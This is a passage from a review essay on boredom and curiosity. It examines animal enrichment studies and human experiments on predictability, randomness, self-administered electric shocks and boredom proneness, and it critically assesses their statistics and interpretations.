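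Enrichment can be useful even when it isn't new. *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, a 2026 review, argues that mice benefit most from being able to hide, build nests and regulate their contact with other mice. A nest may remain valuable to a mouse that is already familiar with it.

Objects that attract animals mainly because they are new should lose their effect sooner, so keepers replace them. The mink received new objects monthly, and some of the piglets in Valfré and colleagues' study received them weekly. These schedules reflect how long people expect an object to stay interesting, but don't measure how long it does.

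Valfré and colleagues compared rotating objects with a fixed set in 675 newly weaned piglets in 15 pens. One group had only plastic chains. A second had chains plus either a plastic pipe device or a sisal rope, which the experimenters alternated every seven days. A third had all three objects all the time. Piglets in the second and third groups did better than those with only chains, especially in coping with an unpleasant sound and in biological markers of stress. The experiment does not isolate the effect of novelty, because the piglets with rotating objects had two at a time while those with the fixed set had three.

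Novelty may add to the benefit of ordinary enrichment. *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) cites an unpublished thesis on laboratory ferrets that already had standard enrichment. The ferrets spent less time scratching at the exit, staring out of the cage and lying awake when they also received new items.

Puzzles and choices might hold animals' interest longer than objects do. *Is boredom an animal welfare concern* suggests offering animals suitable mental challenges and letting them choose how much stimulation they get. But animals seem to tire of problems they have already solved. Burn and colleagues' rat paper describes Alex, an African grey parrot who named and counted objects perfectly in early sessions, then made many errors and asked for food, water or a return to his cage. Rhesus monkeys that had mastered sequences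 of button presses began making consistent errors, apparently to trigger a 30-minute break, after which they went back to their cages. They did this most when rewards were scarce or they had eaten enough, so the falling value of the reward may explain the errors as well as boredom does.

The rat experiment tested whether variety keeps a task interesting. Each of 20 rats searched for buried food in ten two-minute trials. In the monotonous version, the flavour, the digging material, and the stone and tile that marked the bowls stayed the same. In the varied version, they changed on every trial. Each rat did both versions on different days. Both versions required the same movements, so physical fatigue could not easily explain a difference.

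Towards the end, the rats touched a box associated with leaving the arena 3.4 times a minute in the monotonous version and 2.3 times in the varied one, so the variety may have made them less eager to leave. No other difference between the versions was significant. The rats kept eating the food in both, and the only three that jumped out of the arena were doing the varied version. High-pitched chirps, which can indicate a positive state, occurred in 50% of sessions at the start and 26% at the end, with no clear difference between versions.

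### An unpleasant state, or a lack of information?

Approaching something it normally avoids is stronger evidence that an animal is in an unpleasant state than exploration alone. The mice's heart rates also fell after they poked the hole. Yawata and colleagues interpret this as relief from stress, although a puff of air in the face might slow the heart by reflex. Neither finding shows what the animals felt. Seiler and Dan write that tests based on seeking stimulation can't distinguish boredom from curiosity, since both lead to exploration. They recommend trying such tests on people first, to see whether the behaviour matches how bored or curious people say they are.

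Another approach is to see how hard an animal will work for a change. Meagher and Mason suggest weighting the door to an enriched cage and testing whether the mink that showed the most interest in the stimuli push hardest. This would measure how much the mink want the enriched cage, but they might want it for the water rather than to escape monotony.

The same difficulty affects most comparisons of housing. The enriched mink had about three times the floor space of the others, as well as water and movable objects. The ferrets' playtime included a different room and a familiar person. *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice* (2025) describes an experiment in which enriched rats lived eight to a cage with tunnels and ladders, while the others lived alone in standard cages. The enriched rats were later less active in an open arena, but company could have caused this as easily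 as the tunnels and ladders.

Yawata and colleagues' two chambers were the same size, and the mice were alone in both, so differences in space or company do not explain the result. But the toys gave the mice things to do as well as things to learn. Burn and colleagues' foraging task comes closest to changing only the variety of what an animal perceives, and its effect was small.

Previous experience further complicates the comparison. De Angelis, Ferroni and colleagues (2025), in *How does the previous environment affect pigs' responses*, found that observers rated pigs moved from an enriched pen to a barren one as "tired/bored" more consistently than pigs that had always lived in barren conditions. Both groups now had equally little to learn, so the ratings, though only people's impressions of the pigs, fit theories in which boredom depends on what an animal has come to expect.

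*Animal boredom*, a project at BOKU, a university in Vienna, separates the amount of stimulation from its variety. It compares pigs in barren pens, enriched pens that stay the same, and pens that vary over time. The researchers predict that pigs in the unchanging enriched pens will fall between the other two groups. The design does not compare a learnable pattern of changes with a random one, so it would not show whether pigs want changes they can learn from or any change at all.

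## Experiments on predictability and randomness in people

Unlike the rats and monkeys, people in several experiments had to choose between something learnable and something random, and could also say how bored they were. They tend to report that randomness is boring but do not always leave it.

### Predicting numbers

Geana and colleagues asked 25 Princeton undergraduates to predict numbers between 0 and 100 that appeared one at a time on a screen. The closer the guess, the more points the student earned. There were three kinds of game, each 30 numbers long:

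- **Certain:** the number appeared before the student guessed, so the student only had to copy it.
- **Learnable:** the numbers clustered around a hidden average that stayed the same throughout the game.
- **Random:** every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely each time.

In a learnable game, guesses improve as the student works out the average. In a random game, the best strategy is to guess 50 every time, which misses by 25 on average, and practice can't improve on that.

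Each student played 24 games in about an hour and regularly rated their boredom on a slider. They found the certain games most boring and the learnable games least boring, with the random games in between. *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015), a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiments in more detail, gives average ratings of 80 for the certain games, 63 for the random ones and 41 for the learnable ones, but reports that the middle position of the random games was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence about certainty than about randomness. Even so, the certain games might have been boring because copying a number requires no thought.

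The timing of the boredom is more suggestive of noise rejection, in which interest should last as long as there might be something to learn. In random games, the ratings started close to those for learnable games, rose about halfway through, a little over a minute in, and ended close to those for certain games. Geana attributes this to students needing several numbers to be sure there was no pattern. But boredom rose during all three kinds of game, and a statistical test found no difference in how it rose. The late rise in the random games could therefore be partly chance.

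Geana's group also found that students were less bored in games where their prediction errors changed more. The conference paper reports that this change accounted for 26% of the variation in boredom, but the thesis reports 58% for what appears to be the same analysis. The measure is also doubtful. It averages the differences between consecutive errors, so if rises and falls cancel out, it depends only on the first and last errors of the game. If they do not cancel out, random games should show the most change, even though there is nothing to learn in them.

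### Leaving games that paid well

In the second experiment, 20 students could end a game whenever they liked by pressing a reset button. Otherwise it continued for up to 100 numbers. The next game was equally likely to be any of the three kinds, and the session lasted about 50 minutes however many games a student played. Students received $12 plus up to $7 depending on their points.

Students would have earned the most by staying in every certain game until it ended and leaving the learnable and random games immediately, but nobody did this. They stayed longest in the learnable games and left the certain ones early, which Geana estimates cost them one or two dollars. They stayed about as long in certain games as in random ones.

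The early exits from certain games are good evidence that people will give up some money to avoid a task with nothing to learn, though the amount was small. Geana mentions a pilot study in which people offered up to $40 for a monotonous task still quit too early to maximize their earnings.

The exits from random games are harder to interpret because those games also paid badly. A student who cared only about money would have left them too. Comparing random games with learnable ones does not solve this problem, since students earned more points in the learnable games as their guesses improved.

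### Better and worse alternatives

The third experiment tested whether boredom depends on what else a person could be doing. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between pairs of slot machines, knowing what they would do afterwards. Ten were going to watch an educational video, ten to count the words in an article about mathematical typography, eleven to play a colour-matching game and nine to play more slot machines. The experimenters reminded them three times of the task that would follow.

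Students who expected the video rated the slot machines as more boring than students who expected to count words did, although both groups played the same game. The other two groups fell in between. This fits the opportunity-cost theories, though the students expecting the video may simply have judged the game by a higher standard.

Students who found the task more boring also explored more. At the start of each game, students had to play one machine three times and the other once, so they knew less about the second. They then had one free choice or six. In games with six free choices, the more bored students chose the less familiar machine more often, and their choices were also more haphazard. The correlation was not significant in games with one free choice, where exploring could not improve later choices. Boredom may have encouraged students to look for information, but bored students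 may also have been paying less attention, which could explain the haphazard choices.

The thesis also describes an archery game built on Geana's model of information patches. The 20 players stayed longer with later waves of enemies than with earlier ones, as the model predicts. However, they had only 150 arrows for up to 245 enemies, so anyone who saved arrows in early waves could stay longer with later ones. The experimenters did not measure boredom in this game.

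Some of the statistics in the conference paper do not match its sample sizes. The degrees of freedom reported with a statistical test depend on how many people and conditions it included. If 25 students each played three kinds of game, the comparison of boredom ratings should ordinarily have 2 and 48 degrees of freedom. The paper reports 2 and 60, which would fit 31 students, and its test of boredom over time has 2 and 18, which would fit ten. In the second experiment, the figures imply 24 people instead of 20. In the third, the comparison between the video and word-counting groups has 15 degrees of freedom, but 20 people would give 18. The paper also calls this a paired test, although the groups contained different people. Leaving some people out could explain the figures that are too low, but not those that are too high. The general pattern may still be right, but the exact significance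 levels are unreliable.

### Neither too simple nor too complex

Many psychologists think people's interest follows an inverted U, peaking at intermediate complexity. If so, people should turn away from both monotony and noise.

The best-known evidence comes from infants. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. The front of each box repeatedly rose to reveal either a toy or an empty space. Some boxes nearly always held the toy, some hardly ever did, and others held it some of the time. Each sequence continued until the infant looked away for a second.

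The researchers measured how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner that had seen the same sequence and started with no expectation either way:

information = −log₂(probability of the event)

After four appearances in a row, this learner assigns a probability of 5/6 to another, so a fifth appearance carries about 0.26 bits of information and an empty box carries about 2.6. Infants were least likely to look away during events carrying about 1.25 bits, which have a probability of about 42%, and more likely to look away during events that were much more or much less predictable.

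The effect was small. In the statistical model, each unit of squared distance from average complexity multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy popping out of each. The multiplier was 1.31, or 1.43 when the model accounted for the order of events. In both experiments, the researchers discarded more than a fifth of the trials because the eye-tracker failed to track the infant's eyes.

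This result gives no reason to expect infants to reject noise. The complex events they turned away from were mostly rare exceptions in otherwise regular sequences, such as an empty box after ten appearances. In the most random box, a toy would appear at random half the time. Once the ideal learner had seen enough of that box, every event would carry about 1 bit, close to the amount that held infants' attention best. The experiment's curve therefore suggests that infants would like the most random box.

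According to *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, infants in classic experiments with still patterns looked longer at checkerboards with more squares, and the highest level of complexity they preferred rose with age. Both findings are compatible with an inverted U whose peak moves with age, but the first shows only the rising side. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence that children are least likely to disengage from information of medium complexity and that adults prefer images of medium complexity.

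### Problems with the inverted U

Because the peak can move, researchers can fit the claim to any preference after the fact by adjusting where the peak lies, just as they can with the middle-zone theory of boredom. Kidd and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for estimating complexity from the same looking behaviour that complexity was supposed to explain. They avoid this problem by using an ideal learner to fix the complexity of each event in advance.

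Interest also does not always fall when complexity is high. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) had people repeatedly choose between two buttons. Each click showed a picture of an everyday object or played a spoken word. In the most extreme version with pictures, one button always showed the same picture, while the other drew from a collection of 449. Neither button gave any reward. Within a few tens of clicks, people were choosing the varied button about 80% of the time.

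In a further experiment, 148 people chose between collections of 1 to 64 pictures. The ratio of the two sizes did not fully explain their choices. People favoured 8 pictures over 1 more strongly than 64 over 8, though the larger collection was eight times the size of the smaller in both cases.

Entropy, the average unpredictability of what people had actually seen, explained the difference better. Seeing eight pictures equally often gives an entropy of 3 bits, and seeing 64 equally often would give 6 bits. But after 20 clicks a person can have seen at most 20 different pictures, which limits the entropy to about 4.3 bits. The larger collection therefore had less of an advantage over the collection of 8 than its size suggests. People chose a button more often as its entropy advantage grew, though the effect eventually levelled off without reversing. A model that combined entropy with each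 person's habitual preference for one button predicted up to 77% of choices correctly.

The program drew the pictures at random, so people were choosing randomness they could not learn to predict over predictability. An agent with a bonus for prediction error would have done the same. However, the experiment did not include a learnable alternative, and a picture of a recognisable object is more interesting than a screen of static. The variety did not prevent boredom. Among 201 participants who rated their boredom before and after the task, the average rose from 35% of the scale to 91%, whichever button they preferred.

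### When moderate uncertainty attracts

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that the inverted U appears in some situations and not in others. They object that theories based on intermediate complexity have trouble explaining why people are drawn to completely new things, while theories based on novelty can't explain why people sometimes prefer what they partly know. In their model, curiosity depends on how much one more encounter would improve a person's ability to respond correctly in future:

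curiosity = p × γ × e^(−γh)

Here p is the chance that the item will come up again, h is the number of times the person has encountered it, and γ is how quickly they learn about it.

Suppose γ is 0.2. If every item is equally likely to come up again, curiosity is highest for something completely new. It falls to 37% of its starting level after five encounters and to 2% after 20. But if common items are more likely to return, so that p is proportional to h, learning about a rare item has little value. Curiosity then starts at zero, peaks at five encounters, and falls to about a fifth of its peak by 20.

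Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. About 250 people rated how confident they were that they knew each answer. They then learned how the experimenters would select ten of the questions for a paid quiz, and chose which answers to see, waiting ten seconds for each. Their choices depended on which answers they expected to be useful in the quiz. People who expected mostly questions they had felt confident about showed an inverted U, looking up answers most often when they were moderately confident. Among people who expected a random selection, lookups fell steadily as confidence rose.

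In a second experiment, people had 30 guesses to practise three games, which involved finding sequences of one, three or six key presses. They used the most guesses on the three-press game. But if they had practised more beforehand, or if they knew that the six-press game, the hardest, had an 80% chance of appearing in the paid round, they used the most on that game.

A preference for moderate difficulty can therefore reflect a reasonable expectation about what will be useful. The model also implies that people will reject noise, because γ is zero for a source that nobody can learn to predict, which makes the formula zero. But people have to estimate γ from experience, and neither experiment included a source with nothing to learn.

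### Choosing between learnable and unlearnable tasks

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, did include one. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a person picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and then found out whether the guess was right.

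In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their food. In the next, they differed in two features, but only one determined the food. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of both features. In the fourth family, the food was random every time, so players could not predict it by finding a rule or memorising the monsters.

Everyone first played 15 practice turns with each family and then had 250 free choices. The experimenters told 196 randomly chosen participants to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. The other 186 could play however they liked. Everyone received $1 regardless of performance.

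| Monster family | Share of choices, no learning goal | Share of choices, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features, one irrelevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features combined | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People with a learning goal chose the random family most often, about 92 times out of 250. People without a learning goal chose it at about the rate expected by chance, and slightly more often than the hardest learnable family. Neither group as a whole avoided the random family.

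Ten and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people are sensitive to learning progress. They fitted a model of each person's choices in which the attraction of a family depended on two quantities:

attraction = a × recent success rate + b × recent learning progress

The success rate covered the last 15 guesses in that family, and learning progress was the change in success from the earlier to the later of those guesses. The weights a and b could differ between people and could be negative.

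The researchers scored each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The model with both quantities averaged 492, compared with 693 for random choice. It also beat the models with only one quantity for 71% of people with a learning goal and 74% of those without.

This shows that recent changes in performance help predict what people choose, but not that people generally seek progress. On a normalised scale, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.06 in the group with a goal and 0.08 in the group without, while individual weights typically varied by more than 0.6 around those averages. Many people must have been indifferent to progress or avoided it. The goal had a much clearer effect on the weight for success. People told to learn tended to choose families where they were making more mistakes, while the others tended to choose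 families where they were doing well.

People whose choices followed learning progress were less drawn to the random family than those who mainly sought difficulty. About 64% of the learning-progress group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the difficulty-seekers. This is the experiment's best evidence that people reject noise, but it applies to a subset of people whom the researchers selected by analysing those same choices.

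Two other experiments support the idea that learning progress holds people's interest. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with a sequence of events while they were making more progress in predicting it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same group found that 102 young children playing a hiding game also preferred characters that were new or offered more progress. All the sequences in both experiments were noisy but learnable, so participants who left one were not rejecting pure noise.

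It is also unclear which measure of progress people might use. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose one that treats worsening performance the same way as improvement, and say new experiments are needed to distinguish the possible definitions. When someone guesses at random, their success rates over seven guesses and the next eight typically differ by about 26 percentage points by luck alone. A learner who treated every such swing as progress would keep finding the random family worth exploring.

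### A human version of the noisy TV

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built an environment closer to the noisy TV used to test artificial agents. People moved between pictures on a screen by clicking one of three discs. The correct clicks led through six pictures to a reward. At the fourth picture, one disc led instead to a set of 50 other pictures. Within that set, two of the three discs led to another of its pictures at random, and the third led back.

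The 57 people in the analysis knew that there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a reward five times. The experimenters randomly chose the value of the reward each person would find and made the chance of reaching the other two negligible, so each person found the same reward all five times.

After finding a reward once, people who had received only 2 francs spent more time among the random pictures than those who had received more. Their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found the 4-franc reward also kept returning to the random pictures, although there was nothing better to find.

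When the experimenters later asked everyone to draw the connections between the pictures, 30 of the 57 drew the entire path from the traps to the last step before the reward, so the participants had not simply got lost. A model that assigned more value to rarely visited pictures described people's choices better than models based on surprise or information gain. An agent seeking information gain would have stopped exploring the random part once it had learned how that part worked.

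Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is more like flicking through television channels than watching static, since each click could bring up a different picture. People who had found only 2 francs also had a good reason to keep looking, even though they looked in the wrong place. The people with 4 francs are therefore more informative, but they explored the random part less. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe it as a summary of behaviour that may not reflect how people think.

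The goal may also have favoured novelty. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports similar results from a task without a random part, suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if asked to draw an accurate map.

### How readily people give up on randomness

How long people persist probably depends on how easily they can recognise randomness. In Geana's game, random numbers were scattered across the whole range, and students encountered the same kind of game repeatedly, so a minute or so could be enough to recognise it. The random monsters were harder to identify as random. Someone guessing blindly has about a 15% chance of getting at least ten of the 15 practice guesses right, and could easily take that as a sign of a rule. People who keep playing may dislike noise as much as those who leave, but have less evidence that it is noise.

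Slow recognition is a less convincing explanation after another hundred guesses, or for people who could draw a map of the route to their reward. The people who persisted longest could hope for a better test score or a larger reward. In both experiments, chance determined who had this incentive, so the incentive must have caused much of the difference in persistence. The instruction to learn about all four monster families also made persistence more reasonable, because it implied that there was something to learn about each.

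Goals do not explain everything, though. Without a learning goal, people still did not avoid the random monsters, and those who mastered all three learnable families preferred the hardest learnable family and the random one. They may have moved on to the random family because it was the only one they had not solved. Individual differences probably matter too. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* notes that people vary widely in how much they explore, possibly because of traits such as impulsivity, so a group average can hide both people who quickly reject noise and people who never do.

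Average behaviour in these experiments therefore only weakly supports noise rejection. Students left Geana's random games early, but leaving also earned them more money. A clearer test would tell half the players in advance which monster family was random. If the informed players avoided it, the others probably kept choosing it because they hoped to find a rule. If the informed players also kept choosing it, knowing there was nothing to learn would not be enough to make people lose interest.

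## Experiments on what people do to escape monotony

In 1954, Bexton, Heron and Scott paid volunteers $20 a day to stay in a small, windowless room with only a bed. The volunteers wore goggles that let in light but hid almost everything else, gloves, cardboard tubes over their forearms and a rubber pillow around their ears. Few of them lasted more than a day, according to *Verveling een negatieve emotie* (Havermans, Vancleef and Nederkoorn, 2017), a Dutch review of research on boredom. They increasingly wanted stimulation, and sang, whistled and tapped on the walls with the tubes. If monotony led to global satiation, they should have grown calmer instead.

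Singing is a mild way to break monotony. Later experimenters offered bored people something unpleasant to see whether they would accept any change at all.

### Electric shocks in an empty room

Wilson et al. (2014), in *Challenges of the disengaged mind*, gave students an electric shock and asked how much of a hypothetical $5 they would pay to avoid another. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room without a phone or anything to read. Their task was to entertain themselves with their thoughts, but they could press a button to get the shock again.

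Among the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men (67%) and 6 of the 24 women (25%) gave themselves at least one. The men averaged about 1.5 shocks, excluding one who shocked himself 190 times (about once every five seconds), and the women averaged 1.0. Wilson et al. concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they pressed the button.

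Students' willingness to pay to avoid the shock seems to have made little difference to whether they shocked themselves. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, report that 25 of all 55 students shocked themselves, which means that 7 of the 13 who would not have paid did so, compared with 18 of the 42 who would have. The shock may not have been very bad. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, note that even the 42 who would have paid rated it 4.1 on average on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, where 5 was neutral.

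Fox and colleagues also point out that most of the 42 never pressed the button. When the experimenters asked the other 18 why they had, 14 mentioned some curiosity about the shock or its effects, and four mentioned boredom. The students who shocked themselves had enjoyed the 15 minutes about as much as those who had not. In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) say they had expected people to enjoy thinking and changed their minds because of the data. So they were not looking for this result, but curiosity could still explain the shocks. The experiment also had no group with something interesting to do, so it can't show that monotony made people press the button more.

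### A dull film compared with better ones

Researchers at Maastricht University added that comparison in *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom* (2015), which reports two parallel experiments with 60 volunteers, according to IOL's *How boredom makes you eat more*. Each person watched the first hour of a documentary about the neuroscientist Eric Kandel on one occasion, and on another watched a clip of about a minute of Kandel playing tennis, repeated for an hour. In one experiment they could eat as many M&M's as they liked, and in the other they could give themselves electric shocks.

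People eat more when they are bored, which could be because boredom makes them want a reward or because eating breaks the monotony. Only the second explanation predicts that they will also give themselves more electric shocks. People ate much more chocolate and gave themselves many more shocks when they watched the same clip repeatedly, so Havermans and colleagues concluded that bored people crave variety rather than reward. However, no participant could choose between chocolate and shocks, so bored people may have wanted any change but still strongly preferred a pleasant one.

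Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues then tested whether any unpleasant emotion would have the same effect. *Is monotony worse than melancholy?* (Jarrett, 2016) describes how they had 69 people watch one of three things for an hour: the Kandel documentary, an 83-second clip from it on repeat, or a sad film about a girl who needed a bone marrow transplant. People who watched the repeated clip gave themselves more shocks than those who watched the documentary, and their strongest shocks were more intense. The sad film had no such effect.

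The difference was largest among people who had ever deliberately injured themselves. They averaged just over 20 shocks with the repeated clip and fewer than two with the documentary. But the experiment included only about 27 such people, or around nine per film, so a few individuals could have strongly influenced these averages.

The Maastricht researchers later gave the effect sizes in these experiments as 0.13 to 0.41 in partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect explains after setting other effects aside. These are moderate to large effects, but a larger experiment in the same laboratory only partly replicated them. In that experiment, 146 people each spent 42 minutes watching a repeated clip, the documentary or a film meant to make them angry. The number of shocks did not differ significantly between conditions until the researchers replaced three extreme counts with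 less extreme ones. After that, boredom increased the number only among people with a history of self-injury. Replacing the counts was reasonable, since one person watching the documentary was more than 11 standard deviations above the average, but the result is fragile because it depends on how three people's shocks were counted.

The same experiment produced better evidence about pain. The machine started at a very weak setting, which people could raise only in small steps. Among the 79 people who used it, those watching the repeated clip chose higher settings, relative to their own pain thresholds, than those watching the documentary. They could have stayed at a painless level, so they apparently wanted more than a slight interruption.

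### Escape, curiosity or suggestion

There are at least three ways to explain why people shock themselves. Danckert (2023) writes that boredom seems so unpleasant that "we seek anything, even hedonically negative actions" to relieve it. People may also be curious about the shock, for example whether it will feel the same the second time or how much they can stand. Or, being alone in a room with a button, they may assume that the experimenter expects them to press it.

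Eder and colleagues ran four experiments, with 254 people in total, to test whether people use shocks to escape from thinking. They set the shocks to be slightly painful for each person, and in the first three experiments they gave people four buttons during a 15-minute wait. People in the first experiment had felt only the "familiar" shock beforehand, while those in the second and third had tried every button.

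| Button | Median presses, first experiment (70 people) | Second experiment (59 people) | Third experiment (34 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | not offered | not offered | 6.5 |
| Mild shock | 3 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Familiar shock | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Strong shock | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Random strength | 2 | 5 | not offered |

Most people tried every kind of shock, and 88% of those in the third experiment shocked themselves even though they had a harmless button. Someone who only wanted to escape their thoughts as painlessly as possible should have used the mildest button available. Eder and colleagues conclude that many people were exploring the shocks out of curiosity.

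These results are evidence against the idea that people seek the least painful escape, but not against the idea that they seek any change, which would also lead them to try all the buttons. The timing is stronger evidence against boredom as the explanation. In the third experiment, people first pressed a button after 47 seconds on average, pressed most often in the first few minutes, and then slowed down. If growing boredom had driven them, they should have pressed more as time went on, as the mice in an empty chamber did with air puffs. People who were more bored gave themselves more shocks in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.31), but there was no significant correlation in the other three.

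The evidence for curiosity has problems too. Eder and colleagues argue that trying the buttons beforehand satisfied some of people's curiosity, because the share who shocked themselves fell from 89% in the first experiment to 80% in the second. They report the fall as statistically significant, but their figure matches a test that treats the 89% as exact instead of as an estimate from 70 people. If both percentages are treated as estimates, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about one time in eight. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 to 22, which would not be expected if curiosity had been satisfied. In an interview for PsyPost's *People shock themselves to avoid thinking* (2022), Eder said that the design was not a fair test of curiosity.

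A better test of curiosity varies how certain the shock is. Eder and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Hsee and Ruan in which people passing the time with prank pens more often clicked pens that might shock them than pens that certainly would. Boredom alone would not explain this difference, since everyone was waiting in the same situation, but uncertainty may also have made the pens more entertaining.

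Several controls help show whether people shocked themselves because the machine's presence suggested it. Wilson et al. explained that the shocks were optional, and in their last two experiments Eder and colleagues excluded five people who had not understood this. The film experiments are more informative because the machine was present whichever film people watched. If its presence alone had prompted the shocks, the repeated clip should not have increased them. But suggestion and curiosity could still have played a part, because people with a good film to watch have less attention to spare for the machine. In the third of Eder and colleagues' experiments, people typically pressed a button six or seven times even though it did nothing, so having buttons to press was evidently somewhat attractive in itself.

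The film comparisons show that monotony can lead people to give themselves more shocks. They don't show whether boredom pushes people towards the shocks or an interesting film keeps them from satisfying their curiosity. Repeated ratings of boredom and a measure of curiosity, as Seiler and Dan recommend, could help distinguish these explanations, but the Maastricht experimenters asked about boredom only before and after the films.

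### Choosing unpleasant pictures

In three experiments from 2019 that did not use shocks, Bench and Lench tested their theory that bored people want emotional change. Lench summarises the theory in a Texas A&M University press article (2025): "we want change, even if that change is unpleasant." *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) describes all three experiments.

In the first experiment, 55 students saw the same neutral pictures, such as a leaf or a light bulb, several times. They could then see more pictures like these or switch to unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half switched, and students who felt more bored were more likely to do so. Boredom proneness did not predict the choice. However, the only new kind of picture was unpleasant, so the students may have tolerated the unpleasantness to see something new.

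The second experiment removed this problem by offering two new sets of pictures, one neutral and one unpleasant. Some of the 150 participants first watched repeated neutral pictures for about 12 minutes, while the others saw them briefly or not at all. Those who watched longer were more likely to choose the unpleasant set, and their stronger desire for novelty helped explain the difference. This is the clearest case of boredom making people favour an unpleasant change over a milder one, although the new neutral set may have been too similar to the earlier pictures to count as a change.

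In the third experiment, 145 people became bored with either pleasant or unpleasant pictures and then chose among four new sets. One set was similar to what they had seen, and the others were more positive, more negative or neutral. More than 70% chose something different, but random choices would have given 75%, because three of the four sets were different. The direction of the choices is more informative, because people tended to switch to the emotional opposite of what had bored them. An undirected push would not favour an emotional contrast over other kinds of change.

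Each person in these experiments made a single choice about pictures, and Bench and Lench did not check whether that choice relieved their boredom. Looking at a few unpleasant pictures is also only a minor discomfort, and someone who looks at a picture of a cockroach out of boredom might not be willing to touch one.

### Taking risks

If bored people want excitement, they might also take more risks. In *Risk-taking increases under boredom*, Kılıç, van Tilburg and Igou (2020) found links between boredom and risk-taking in three studies. In the first, people prone to boredom reported taking more risks with money, health and safety, among other things. In the second, people took more risks as they became more bored over a series of decisions. This does not show that boredom caused the increase, since people also become more tired and practised during a series of decisions.

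In larger experiments, people who were deliberately made bored took no more risks with money than others did. *Does boredom affect economic risk preferences?* (2022) reports four such experiments with more than 1,300 people, using several ways of inducing boredom and several kinds of risky choice. For single decisions, the results rule out even a small increase in risk-taking.

This counts against the idea that boredom makes people reckless in general. It counts less against the idea that boredom pushes people towards change, because choosing a gamble from a list may be no more stimulating than choosing a safe payment. A roulette wheel might attract bored people for the spinning and suspense, even if they care no more than usual about the odds.

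### When something milder is on offer

Most of the shock experiments gave people no pleasant alternative, so they can't show what bored people would prefer. The Maastricht laboratory addressed this in 2023 by replacing the shocks with two four-second sounds, a screaming pig and chirping birds. On a pleasantness scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pig 12 and the birds 81. The 129 participants, nearly all students, then spent 15 minutes typing. Some typed the same word over and over, some described their journey to university, and others described a time when they had been very angry. Everyone could play either sound whenever they liked.

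The bored group played the pig sound about five more times on average than the group describing their journey, and the bird sound about 13 more times. The writing task explained 8% of the variation in how often people played the pig sound and 25% for the bird sound. Boredom increased the use of both sounds, but mostly the pleasant bird sound. However, typing one word takes less concentration than describing a journey, so some of the extra presses may reflect spare attention.

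Bored people were selective in other experiments too. In Eder and colleagues' third experiment, people who had a harmless button used the mild shock significantly more than the strong one, although they did not use the harmless button most. In *Eaten up by boredom* (2015), Moynihan, van Tilburg and colleagues found that boredom's effect on eating did not extend to unexciting healthy food. Pfattheicher and colleagues found in 2020 that boredom made people behave worse towards others, but when they could also do something kind, the effect remained only in people with strong sadistic tendencies.

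Together, the experiments suggest that boredom can make people more willing to accept an unpleasant change, but not that it pushes them towards any change at all. People still care what kind of change it is, and they often prefer a pleasant or mild one if it is interesting enough. It is less clear whether they try the mild option first, because these studies mostly report how often people chose each option, not the order. The order matters because someone who played the pig sound after hearing the bird sounds ten times may have tired of the birds, whereas someone who played the pig sound first wanted something other than the mildest option.

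## Questionnaire studies of boredom proneness

In the same bare room, most students never pressed the shock button, but one pressed it 190 times. Boredom proneness may explain some of that difference. People who score high on questionnaires measuring this trait tend to have more problems than other people, which is awkward for theories that treat boredom as a useful signal.

### The main scales

Richard Farmer and Norman Sundberg published the Boredom Proneness Scale in 1986, and most later work uses it or a shortened version. People rate how much they agree with 28 statements, including "I find it easy to entertain myself" and one about how hard it would be to find an exciting enough job. Agreeing with the first indicates less boredom proneness, so researchers reverse its score. They do the same for nine other statements, which are listed in Carepatron's copy of the questionnaire, *Boredom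 Proneness Scale*.

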